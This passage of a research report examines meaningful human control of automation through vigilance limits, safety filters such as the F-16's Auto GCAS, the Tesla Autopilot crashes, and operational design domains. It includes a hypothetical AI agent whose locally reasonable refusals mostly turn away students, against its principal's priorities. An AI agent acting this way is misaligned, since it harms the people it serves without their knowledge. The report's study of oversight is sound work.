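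Monitoring is also hard: experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

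Bainbridge's operators still meet the feedback loop's action condition, because they can switch to manual control, but they have partly lost the model of the system and the ability to observe it that would make switching useful.

Bainbridge recommends different measures depending on how quickly a process can fail and how easily it can stop:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
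- If a failure takes only seconds, engineers need a reliable automatic response. If they can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process.
- If a failure is somewhat slower, operators can buy time with responses they have practised thoroughly on a realistic simulator.

Operators could also run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills. Automatic systems should fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The most successful automation may require the most operator training, because operators rarely need to step in.

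Bainbridge also thinks it is not enough to give each task to the person or machine that does it better. A computer may be better than the operator at routine control, but routine control is how the operator stays in practice.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short review, and Bainbridge did not test its recommendations. Its evidence also does not show that less automation is always better. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but overall performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. PIARC's guidance for road operators, *Automation and Human Factors*, similarly advises designers to avoid automating so much that users become bored, but also recommends automation to relieve overloaded users.

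### Socio-technical design

Bainbridge focuses on the operator and the computer. Socio-technical design, an older tradition of designing work and technology together, also covers colleagues, managers and the organisation of tasks. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) examines what each set of guidance lacks.

Herrmann and colleagues had earlier drawn up eight rules of thumb for socio-technical systems, based on 17 papers. The rules include making the state of the work visible, letting people vary how they do a task, and balancing a task's effort against its benefit to the person doing it. The researchers checked the categories behind these rules against 306 problems from 13 cases in fields such as health care, manufacturing and education. Only one case involved AI, so Herrmann compared the rules with guidelines from 18 papers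 on human-centred AI. Those guidelines fell into eight groups: transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, variance (offering several possible outputs), well-being and safety.

The socio-technical rules overlap a good deal with the AI guidelines but rely more on people. For example, AI guidelines often treat transparency as a feature of the software. Herrmann points out that users who do not understand an output should also be able to ask a data analyst, a developer or an expert in the subject. Herrmann also thinks that staying in control depends more on how an organisation develops its staff than on screen design.

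Herrmann also qualifies the common advice to provide a stop button, because stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous if some of the people involved do not know it has stopped. A temporary or limited intervention that users can easily reverse is often safer, and lets them explore what would happen if they changed something.

The AI guidelines address fairness better than socio-technical design does. Socio-technical design focuses mostly on the people who work within a system, so people outside it, such as rejected job applicants, are easy to overlook. Herrmann suggests an additional rule that would build fairness into the values of the people inside the system.

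This comparison of texts can reveal missing advice but cannot show that any of the advice works. Herrmann also argues that people may willingly accept some inefficiency to feel in control. That feeling may be good for job satisfaction, but Bainbridge's operators could have it and still be unable to take over when needed.

### The four properties and their origin

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to connect engineering ideas like these with tracking and tracing. They propose that a system under meaningful human control has four properties:

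1. It has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The moral version also covers where the system ought and ought not to act.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context.
3. The relevant people and AI have the ability and authority to control the system, so that the people can act on their responsibility.
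4. The AI's actions have explicit links to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The thirteen authors, all at Delft University of Technology, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design. They used abductive thinking, which here meant reasoning backwards from a desired result to designs that might produce it. They started with the value they wanted, meaningful human control, and the principles that were supposed to deliver it, tracking and tracing. They brainstormed solutions, grouped them by theme and condensed the themes into the four properties. They illustrated the properties with two imagined systems, an automated car and the hiring program.

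The group did not test the properties on data. It was also not independent of the theory, since van den Hoven co-wrote the paper and Santoni de Sio commented on a draft. Because the members came from various disciplines, their list is less likely to have an obvious gap, but another group starting from the same two conditions might have arrived at three properties or six.

The table below compares the properties with the four engineering conditions. The pairings are this report's interpretation, and neither Leveson nor Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make them.

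| Property | Closest engineering condition | What the property adds |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | Goal; also fewer disturbances, as in requisite variety | Whether the goals and the setting are morally acceptable |
| Compatible representations | Model and observability | People and machines also need models of each other |
| Ability and authority | Action, with the model and observation needed to use it | Permission to act, and a fair match with responsibility |
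| Links to responsible people | None | Someone who understands the system and answers for it |

The last row shows the main difference. The fourth property comes from the tracing condition, which has no counterpart in a feedback loop. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C whether or not anybody is answerable for the temperature. Tracking is much closer to the engineering idea of control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. But a feedback loop can serve any goal, including an immoral one.

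Leveson might not regard the missing counterpart as a defect. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends that accident investigators ask why people acted as they did instead of looking for a cause, because looking for a cause tends to become a search for someone to blame. Learning from accidents and tracing responsibility are compatible up to a point. A manufacturer can use a record of who decided what to find where its process went wrong, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect explicit links to help prevent similar accidents. But the manufacturer could learn this without holding anybody responsible, so the case for tracing has to rest on fairness as well as safety.

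### How much the properties establish

According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four might still not be fully under such control. Each property comes in degrees, and deciding how much is enough requires studying the particular setting in detail. The properties do not translate directly into concrete design guidelines, because engineers need different measurements, algorithms and methods for different systems.

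Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also say, less convincingly, that improving any of the properties will improve tracking or tracing, and so lead to more meaningful control. A hospital might start recording which doctor approved each recommendation of a diagnostic program, and remind the doctors that they are responsible, without giving them more time to check. This would improve the links to responsible people, but the doctors would be no better able to prevent a mistake and would be easier to blame for one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as scapegoats, which suggests that designers should not improve one property without checking the others.

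### Calvert's framework

Calvert takes up the problem of getting from such general properties to a particular system. He reviewed work on human control in defence, driving and health care, consulted six experts about related concepts, and combined the results into nine principles. Two of these are tracking and tracing. The others are:

- distinguishing people and machines close to the operation (proximal) from those further away (distal)
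- considering the whole system, including its subsystems
- applying the concept both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones
- updating the system and the people in it
- involving a broad range of stakeholders
- making the roles of person and machine clear where they share control
- providing redundancy, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe

The framework maps who can influence the technology. The machine and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The next layer contains the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the environment in which the machine operates. Government, regulators and society are further out.

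To apply the map, a design team first identifies the subsystems and marks each as proximal or distal. It works out who can control the machine directly, who can influence it from a distance, how control passes from each of them to the machine, and how the machine will respond to human reasons. The team then adapts the result to its field. In Calvert's health care example, a hospital would have to specify whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis made by AI. It would also decide where a doctor must approve the diagnosis before treatment, and have the program alert doctors when its confidence is low.

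The framework puts more emphasis than the four properties do on change after a system's release and on people other than the operator. In Calvert's terms, distal updating is deliberate, as when a manufacturer sends out new software or an employer retrains staff. Proximal updating happens through use, as users gain experience and some machines learn from data. The framework also adds redundancy, which Calvert says was absent from the theory of meaningful human control.

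Calvert collected no data for the framework and describes it as guidance that people should not follow blindly. The framework also helps more with tracing than with tracking. A map of people and organisations can show that nobody is in a position to answer for a machine, but making the machine respond to their reasons is a technical design problem, which Calvert leaves out of the paper's scope.

The account of proximal updating also seems too optimistic. Calvert expects users to get better at exerting control with experience, and assumes that a learning car will follow human reasons more closely over time. But Bainbridge describes operators of automated systems losing skills they seldom have to use, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe drivers who start speeding when the car helps them steer. A design team that uses the framework would need to check whether its users are getting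 better or worse at exerting control, and whether its machine is following human reasons more or less closely.

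## Choosing whose reasons the system follows

A car cannot follow everyone's reasons at once. Its driver may want to overtake, get home by seven and stay alive, while the government wants her to keep to the speed limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave designers to decide which people and which reasons are relevant. To help with this decision, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in 2020 a scale that orders reasons by their distance from an action, along with two rules for choosing between reasons.

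### From steering movements to laws

The scale builds on John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into three tasks: strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control (moving the wheel and pedals). Each task constrains the one below it. In this model, people control a car to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or movements.

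Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this requires too little. Someone who types in a destination would count as controlling the car even if she had no idea how it would get there. The software that turns the wheel would count too, although nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. The model also leaves out everyone except the driver.

They therefore add ideas from the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman distinguished intentions about what to do now from intentions about the future, which belong to larger plans and help people coordinate their activities. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons too, and that they coordinate narrower intentions much as plans do. Several of these reasons can explain a single action. A car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, because she is going home, and because she plans to sleep well and do a good job the next day.

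| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically has it | Michon's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Steer right now | Driver | Operational |
| Manoeuvre | Leave the motorway at this exit | Driver | Tactical |
| Plan | Get home safely | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Law or social norm | Stop and help after an accident | Legislators, society | None |

Reasons near the top of the table are proximal and those near the bottom are distal. Distal reasons are usually further from the action in time and more complex. A plan to drive home breaks down into turns and lane changes, which break down into movements of the wheel. Only the order matters, not the absolute distance. A rover on Mars may respond to a steering command about 14 minutes late, but the command is still more proximal than the mission plan.

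People can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones. For example, a bus passenger wants to reach the station but has no view on when the driver should brake. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, this is why people who never touch the controls can still have some control over a vehicle if it responds to their plans or laws.

### Two rules and two drivers

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how an engineer might use the scale with a simple algorithm:

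1. Follow a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 leaves open, follow the most proximal.

They apply the rules to two imaginary drivers. One, Lucy, distrusts automation and is driving herself home through dense fog. She cannot see a wrecked car blocking her lane. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely, so rule 1 blocks that intention. The car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. Until then, it had let her drive because no more distal reason conflicted with her doing so. If the law had banned manual driving as unsafe, the same rules would have kept her from taking the wheel at all.

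John is driving home from work on autopilot when he reaches the same wreck. The car slows down and starts to pull over. He knows he ought to help but does not feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The wheel and pedals stop working. The car parks itself, turns on its hazard lights and calls the emergency services, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. Rule 1 has blocked both his intention to accelerate and his plan to go home, because both conflict with a legal duty to rescue.

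The two cases are less alike than the algorithm makes them look. Lucy's car overrides her to serve her own plan, and she would presumably approve, whereas John's car imposes a reason that he has rejected. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim only that a car should respond to some of its driver's distal reasons and some of other people's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which. They say that they are not advocating cars like John's.

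### Where the rules break down

The rules are useful only once the car has detected a conflict, which is the hard part. Lucy's car has to detect the wreck in fog and predict that she will hit it. John's car has to determine that there has been an accident and nobody is dealing with it. If an ambulance crew has already arrived, a parked car may only obstruct them.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the machine itself does not need to understand reasons, because the system also includes people and surroundings that can help make its behavior fit those reasons. For example, a town that wants drivers to slow down near a school can build a speed bump. But this answer works better for reasons that planners can foresee than for ones they can't, such as a wreck that appeared ten minutes ago.

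Two reasons may also be equally distant. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it. One traffic law requires the car to stay where it is and another requires it to make way. Neither law is more distal or more proximal than the other, so rule 1 blocks neither and rule 2 gives no way to choose between them. Since distance depends on both time and complexity, it will sometimes be unclear which of two reasons is more distant.

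A more basic problem is that a reason's distance doesn't measure its importance. If a driver is slightly over the speed limit because her passenger is bleeding badly, rule 1 favours the speed limit, however empty the road. A designer could place a norm about saving lives further out than the speed limit, but would then be ranking reasons by importance rather than distance.

Taken literally, rule 1 also lets a reason that has been ruled out block other reasons. Suppose a driver wants to stop for coffee and plans to reach a wedding on time, which she can now do only by speeding. The speed limit blocks the wedding plan. But the coffee stop conflicts with the wedding plan, which is more distal, so rule 1 blocks the coffee stop too, even though the wedding plan has already been blocked. An engineer could fix this by starting with the most distal reasons and discarding whatever they block before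 considering less distal ones.

The order itself cannot be fixed in the same way, because putting the law above the driver is a political choice. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that their rules favour safety over individual freedom. Another designer could give more weight to the user's proximal reasons. The results also depend on what the laws are. A government order for cars to keep passengers away from a protest would rank as high on the scale as an order to slow down near schools. The tracking condition refers to moral reasons, which might exclude the first order, but someone has to judge that before using the scale.

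### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot struck a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. According to EHS Today (2017), the driver had set the speed to 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes of automated driving. In the US road safety regulator's *Investigation PE 16-007*, Habib found that the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did nothing to avoid the collision.

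The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that it failed in two ways to respond to a more distal reason, his wish to arrive alive. It did not detect the truck, and earlier in the journey it did not detect that he was in no position to step in. A car that could detect this might have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he ignored its warnings.

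More automation can therefore mean more human control. A car that can pull over by itself does more of the driving than the 2016 Tesla did, but it follows the driver's plan more closely. The extra automation has to serve a relevant reason, though. If a car parked itself every time the driver glanced at the radio, it would be more automated without following anyone's plan.

The official investigators reached similar conclusions without the scale. Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reports that they blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which they attributed to overreliance on the automation. They added that the design had permitted long periods of disengagement, and that the risk of misuse would remain unless operating limits restricted such systems to suitable conditions. The scale explains why a car with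 working brakes was still out of control, but it is harder to show that using it would have helped Tesla's engineers find anything that ordinary safety engineering would have missed.

Another driver died in a similar crash in March 2019, when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Even together, the two crashes are not enough to show that either man would have survived if his car had pulled itself over.

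### An F-16 that overrides its pilot

Better evidence comes from an F-16 that already does something like what Lucy's car does. In the same month as the Williston crash, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning the aircraft at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

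The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. As Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then returns control.

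Engineers call this kind of device run time assurance, or a safety filter. The filter receives the state of the aircraft, *x*, and the pilot's command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and it outputs the command that the aircraft actually carries out, *u*<sub>act</sub>. In general terms, it has to:

minimise ‖*u*<sub>act</sub> − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖, while keeping *x* in the safe set

The filter therefore changes the pilot's command as little as safety allows. The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit the wall but is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop. Auto GCAS is a simple version of such a filter that leaves the pilot's commands alone until the last moment and then substitutes one fixed manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) points out that such a supervisor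 can watch over a complex automatic flight controller as well as a human pilot.

This resembles rule 1, since the system follows the pilot's proximal commands until they conflict with the more distal aim of staying alive. But the F-16's designers had a much easier task than the designers of a car like John's. They had only one distal reason to protect, and the system can use geometry and physics to detect a conflict with it, such as a mountain in the plane's path, without interpreting the pilot's values.

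Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023). The Air Force had predicted, from past accident rates, that it would save 10 lives over the fleet's remaining service. In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

These figures are good evidence that the override works, because a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would be very unlikely to recover without it. Pilots do sometimes help, and Popular Science describes two who regained consciousness during the climb and assisted. The figures are weaker evidence for broader claims. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which F-16s fly into the ground. Checking this would require data on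 the crashes it failed to prevent as well as the rescues. The record also concerns a single measure, and engineers began work on Auto GCAS in the 1980s, long before anyone wrote about tracking conditions.

The order of its requirements is more surprising, because preventing collisions, the system's purpose, comes after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots have to fly low and aim at things on the ground, and they will switch off a device that keeps taking the controls. Hobbs and Li report that one pilot told researchers a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system therefore waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. Unnecessary or badly timed interventions are still a problem, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes a new design to avoid them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules lack this restraint, because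 any conflict with a more distal reason, however doubtful, is enough to block the driver.

Pilots also accept beforehand that the system may override them. Edwards AFB reports that pilots in the student's squadron are briefed on the system and check that it is on as part of their checklist. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, they can also override it. John can't override his car, and it acts for a reason that is not his. The F-16 example therefore supports building cars like Lucy's but has little bearing on cars like John's. It also doesn't show that automatic overrides are safe in general, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that they aren't.

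### Having a reason and being moved by one

The scale does not define what a reason is. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly write about intentions, plans and norms. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that an intention is not a reason, and argues that designers need to know which of the two a system should track.

A motivating reason is the belief and desire that someone acts on, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. Both kinds occur all along the scale, since people can be wrong about their careers as well as about the weather.

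Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons. The tracking condition is plausible because of theories of responsibility, and those theories excuse the drug addict even though he has plenty of motivating reasons. This reading also fits Lucy's case, because the wreck is a reason for her to swerve whether or not she knows about it.

But it creates a difficulty about responsibility, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

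1. An account of meaningful human control should settle who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important role in settling this, because the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people in control.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this role.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. For example, if you should visit a woman in hospital because it would produce happiness, your reason is neutral, and visiting a stranger would be just as good if it produced as much happiness. If you should visit her because she is your mother, the reason is relative to you. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a car that brakes for a pedestrian is responding to a reason that the driver,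 the designer and the regulator all share, so nobody can tell from the braking which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account can deny that all reasons are neutral, which conflicts with many moral theories. They can track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then theories of responsibility no longer support the account. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing for that instead. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, and this seems right. A car can already respond to legislators' reasons while an engineer answers for it, so little is lost by separating whose reasons a system follows from who is responsible for it.

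*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues differently that a reason belongs to a person because of their role. A professor's reason to make time for her students is hers because she supervises them, even if its ultimate basis is neutral. The paper accepts that this limits the theory to cases where someone has a suitable role. The theory doesn't cover John's duty to rescue, because anyone who drove past the wreck would have the same duty.

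Kozlovski has another objection to tracking only normative reasons. A gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, but most people would not want the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could answer that respect for a passenger's choices is itself a normative reason. That may well be true, but designers of a car that tracks normative reasons would then need a theory of when it should let people make mistakes. Kozlovski mentions the more practical option of excluding the choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

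### When reasons do not settle the matter

Even when a designer has found the relevant reasons and they are all good, those reasons may not determine what to do. Kozlovski argues that this happens often. One example, from Raz, is a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a small rise in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice, and such a rise plainly might not.

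Kozlovski argues that the scale of reasons cannot deal with cases such as an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages, where justice, deterrence and reconciliation favour different responses. Kozlovski considers it absurd to have a program give each reason a "proximity value" and calculate the answer, because justice and reconciliation have no common unit.

This objection is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who only need to rank reasons by distance and say that proximity is not an absolute value. But a weaker version of it still holds. A ranking doesn't help if the competing reasons are about equally distant, as they seem to be in the mutiny. Even if one were more distal, that would be a poor basis for executing or pardoning anyone.

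Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose the reasons would support giving an organ to either of two patients, and a program recommends patient A over patient B. A doctor who has to justify the choice needs to know why the program recommended A. If the program's only stated reason is A's age, she still cannot explain the decision, because other factors favoured B. She may also be reluctant to overrule a recommendation that is neither right nor wrong, in which case the program in effect makes the decision.

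Kozlovski discusses several possible responses without settling on one:

- **Make the standard more precise.** A hospital could decide that "benefit" means expected years of life. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but the hospital can publish it and apply it consistently.
- **Let a person commit.** The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when options are "on a par", a person can commit to one of them and so create a new reason for it.
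- **Have the program abstain.** It would then make no recommendation in such cases. If they are common, the program may not be much use.

Chang's idea is the most promising for human control. When reasons don't settle a choice, a person's decision makes a difference, and a machine can track that decision like any other reason. But the person needs time to decide. A surgeon can think about a transplant for an hour, while a driver has to decide beforehand how the car should behave at the ambulance and the red light, because the car cannot abstain in the middle of a junction.

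### AI agents

AI agents widen the gap between proximal and distal reasons because they take many small actions with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. It has a good local reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would be appalled. She could have missed this pattern even if she had approved each refusal individually.

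The paper proposes that she write down her distal reasons before the agent starts, in a document called a normative agenda. The agenda covers the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. She then inspects what the agent has done over time and revises the agenda. The agent tracks the agenda only if changing it changes what the agent does.

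Inspection can also reveal reasons she did not know she had. She may not think to write down that students come first until she sees a week of refusals. Where her reasons do not settle a case, the agent's choice may prompt her to make up her mind, much as Chang recommends. This procedure is more realistic than the two-rule algorithm, which requires a complete list of reasons at the start.

It also takes a lot of attention from someone who hired an agent to save time. The paper concedes that people may turn the agenda and the inspections into a ritual that changes nothing. If current technology cannot make an agent follow its agenda, the paper recommends waiting to deploy it in high-risk work. The proposal is philosophical and the secretary agent is a thought experiment, so it is still unknown whether people would keep up the inspections.

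AI companies already have to rank reasons. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, set out a chain of command in which the company's instructions came first, then the developer's, then the user's. This ranks people instead of distances, but the effect is similar to putting the law above the driver. OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue by themselves, because otherwise it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to any carmaker that decides when John has to stop.

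Developers and users could override many of the Model Spec's guidelines within boundaries set by OpenAI. OpenAI wanted the document's preamble to help resolve ambiguity about how it applied. In terms of the scale, an instruction is good evidence of a person's distal reasons, but it can depart from them, as Lucy's steering did. A model that follows instructions therefore has to recognise when this happens, and the two rules leave the same problem of detecting conflicts unsolved. The model can also make the opposite mistake and read more into an instruction than the person meant.

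## Limiting where and when the system may act

The two rules for choosing between reasons work only if a machine can detect a conflict as it arises. Designers can partly avoid this problem by restricting the machine to its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For a steering assistant, these conditions might be good visibility and a motorway with clear lane markings.

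A human driver is responsible outside the domain, so a carmaker can reduce its own responsibility by defining the domain narrowly, even if drivers can still use the system elsewhere.

### Can and ought

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues find this definition too technical. Engineers use it mainly to extend the conditions in which the automation functions, and pay little attention to its wider effects on society. The moral operational design domain also covers where the system ought and ought not to act. A hammer can injure a person as easily as it can drive a nail, but only driving nails is an acceptable use. People know this from common sense, and a user who injures someone with a hammer is responsible unless the head came loose. People have no similar common sense about the acceptable uses of software that scores faces.

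Moral reasons can widen a system's domain as well as narrow it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include the independence of older people among their reasons for automated cars. A car that drives itself only on motorways does little for someone who can no longer drive to a clinic across town, so engineers have a reason to make it work on city streets, though safety is a reason not to allow self-driving there until it does.

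Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require the domain to be explicit, and the system to contain some means of staying inside it. A design team would have to go through roughly five steps:

1. **List the conditions.** Some are material, such as road layout, obstacles and weather. Others are relational, such as how the driver deals with the car and how pedestrians are likely to behave around it.
2. **Find the moral reasons.** The team reviews past cases and holds interviews and workshops with the people affected.
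3. **Set the boundaries.** It turns the reasons into conditions that software or a person can check.
4. **Enforce them.** It builds in something that stops the system from acting outside the boundaries.
5. **Plan for the edge.** It decides what happens when the system is about to leave its domain, or when nobody is sure whether it has.

### Enforcing a limit

Geofencing is the simplest way to enforce a limit on where a machine may act. Software compares the machine's position with a map and prevents it from operating outside a marked area. The marked area has to be smaller than the area in which the machine is safe, because the machine needs room to stop. A car braking from speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before stopping. At 69 mph (about 31 metres per second) and a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is about 240 metres, so the car has to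 start braking at least that far before the edge of the safe area.

Envelope protection limits commands instead of places. In some aircraft, it blocks pilot commands that would take the aircraft beyond its operating limits. The F-16's collision avoidance system is similar. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest extending the idea to systems that have no physical body. A hiring program could, for instance, block a pass mark that would reject every applicant over 50.

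A fallback state is a condition in which little can go wrong while people work out what to do. An automated car, for example, may pull over and park. But some systems have no such state, or have one only some of the time. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a tunnel may be in more danger than one that keeps going. If the fallback is to return control to a driver, its safety depends on how ready the driver is to take over.

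Planners can also change the surroundings. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars. Motorways were built for human drivers, but they also suit a steering assistant that cannot detect a truck coming from the side, because they have no crossing traffic.

A carmaker can change a geofence with a software update, but rebuilding a road is slow and affects other people. A separate lane takes space from buses, cyclists or ordinary cars. In 2000, Florida's transport department drafted a plan to widen the highway in Delray Beach where a Tesla driver later died. Construction had not begun twenty years later, and the extra lanes would not have removed the crossing traffic.

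### Boundaries for a hiring program

The hiring program that scores video interviews shows how a team might use people's reasons to set boundaries. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on those employees' annual performance reviews. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues name three reasons that could matter: the employer may want to reduce discrimination, it may want to attract more applicants, and applicants may want control over how they present themselves. The boundaries below are hypothetical.

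| Reason | Possible boundary | At the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce discrimination | Score only the kinds of applicant for whom staff have checked the program's errors | A recruiter watches the interview |
| Let applicants control how they present themselves | Score what people say, but not their faces or voices | An applicant can ask to speak to a recruiter instead |
| Attract more applicants | Use the program only in the first round, and cap the share it may reject | A recruiter reviews those just below the pass mark |

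The first row depends on the training data. If few current employees have a stammer, the program has had little chance to learn how a good candidate with a stammer sounds. A team that measured only average accuracy might not notice this technical limit. The team can work out where to look by asking who could suffer discrimination.

The reasons also conflict. Ignoring faces and voices may make the scores less accurate, if those features predict anything about performance. The employer bought the program to save on screening staff, so every interview that goes to a recruiter reduces the saving. If most interviews go to recruiters, the employer may conclude that it should not use the program at all, a decision that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly say people should be able to make.

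### Blurred boundaries

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral boundaries less exact than physical ones, such as the end of a motorway, because what matters morally is hard to quantify and people disagree about it. Engineers can try to guarantee that the probability of a bad outcome stays below some limit, but such guarantees may not hold outside the laboratory.

US investigators opened an inquiry in 2026 after a driverless taxi struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A town might want to ban such taxis near schools when children arrive and leave. But if the taxis hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, a ban could put children at greater risk, and parents without cars may depend on the taxis. Even with better sensors, the town would have to judge how much weight each concern deserves.

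Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that people, not the AI, should decide whether and when a system may leave its moral domain. This is reasonable but incomplete, because it also matters which people decide. Someone who gains from crossing a boundary, such as a recruiter with 300 interviews to get through, is badly placed to judge it alone. The people affected should have a say in where the boundary lies, and whoever grants exceptions needs enough time and information to consider them, both of which a driver at 70 mph lacks. There is a good case for automatically enforcing limits that a machine can check, such as staying on roads without crossing traffic.

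### The Delray Beach crash

On 1 March 2019, a man was driving his Tesla along US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. He switched on Autopilot's steering about ten seconds before the car hit a truck crossing the road. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died.

According to the NTSB, the owner's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways with no cross traffic. The five-mile stretch around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways. The driver could still switch Autopilot on there because the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

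No other safeguard made up for the missing limit. Tesla told investigators that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at 69 mph it would have given its first reminder only after about 25 seconds without hands detected. The instruction in the manual was therefore the main protection against crossing traffic, the hazard that killed the driver.

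After the similar crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It judged five of the responses acceptable, but Tesla had not formally replied by January 2020. During another investigation, Tesla argued that limits on operating conditions do not apply to a driver-supervised system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. The company said Autopilot was also safe on undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive.

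That condition is the argument's weak point. The NTSB had found that drivers are poor at monitoring automation, which agrees with the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited in 1983. It also noted that such cars could already identify the type of road they were on. Tesla's software could therefore have enforced the limit more reliably than the drivers Tesla asked to enforce it.

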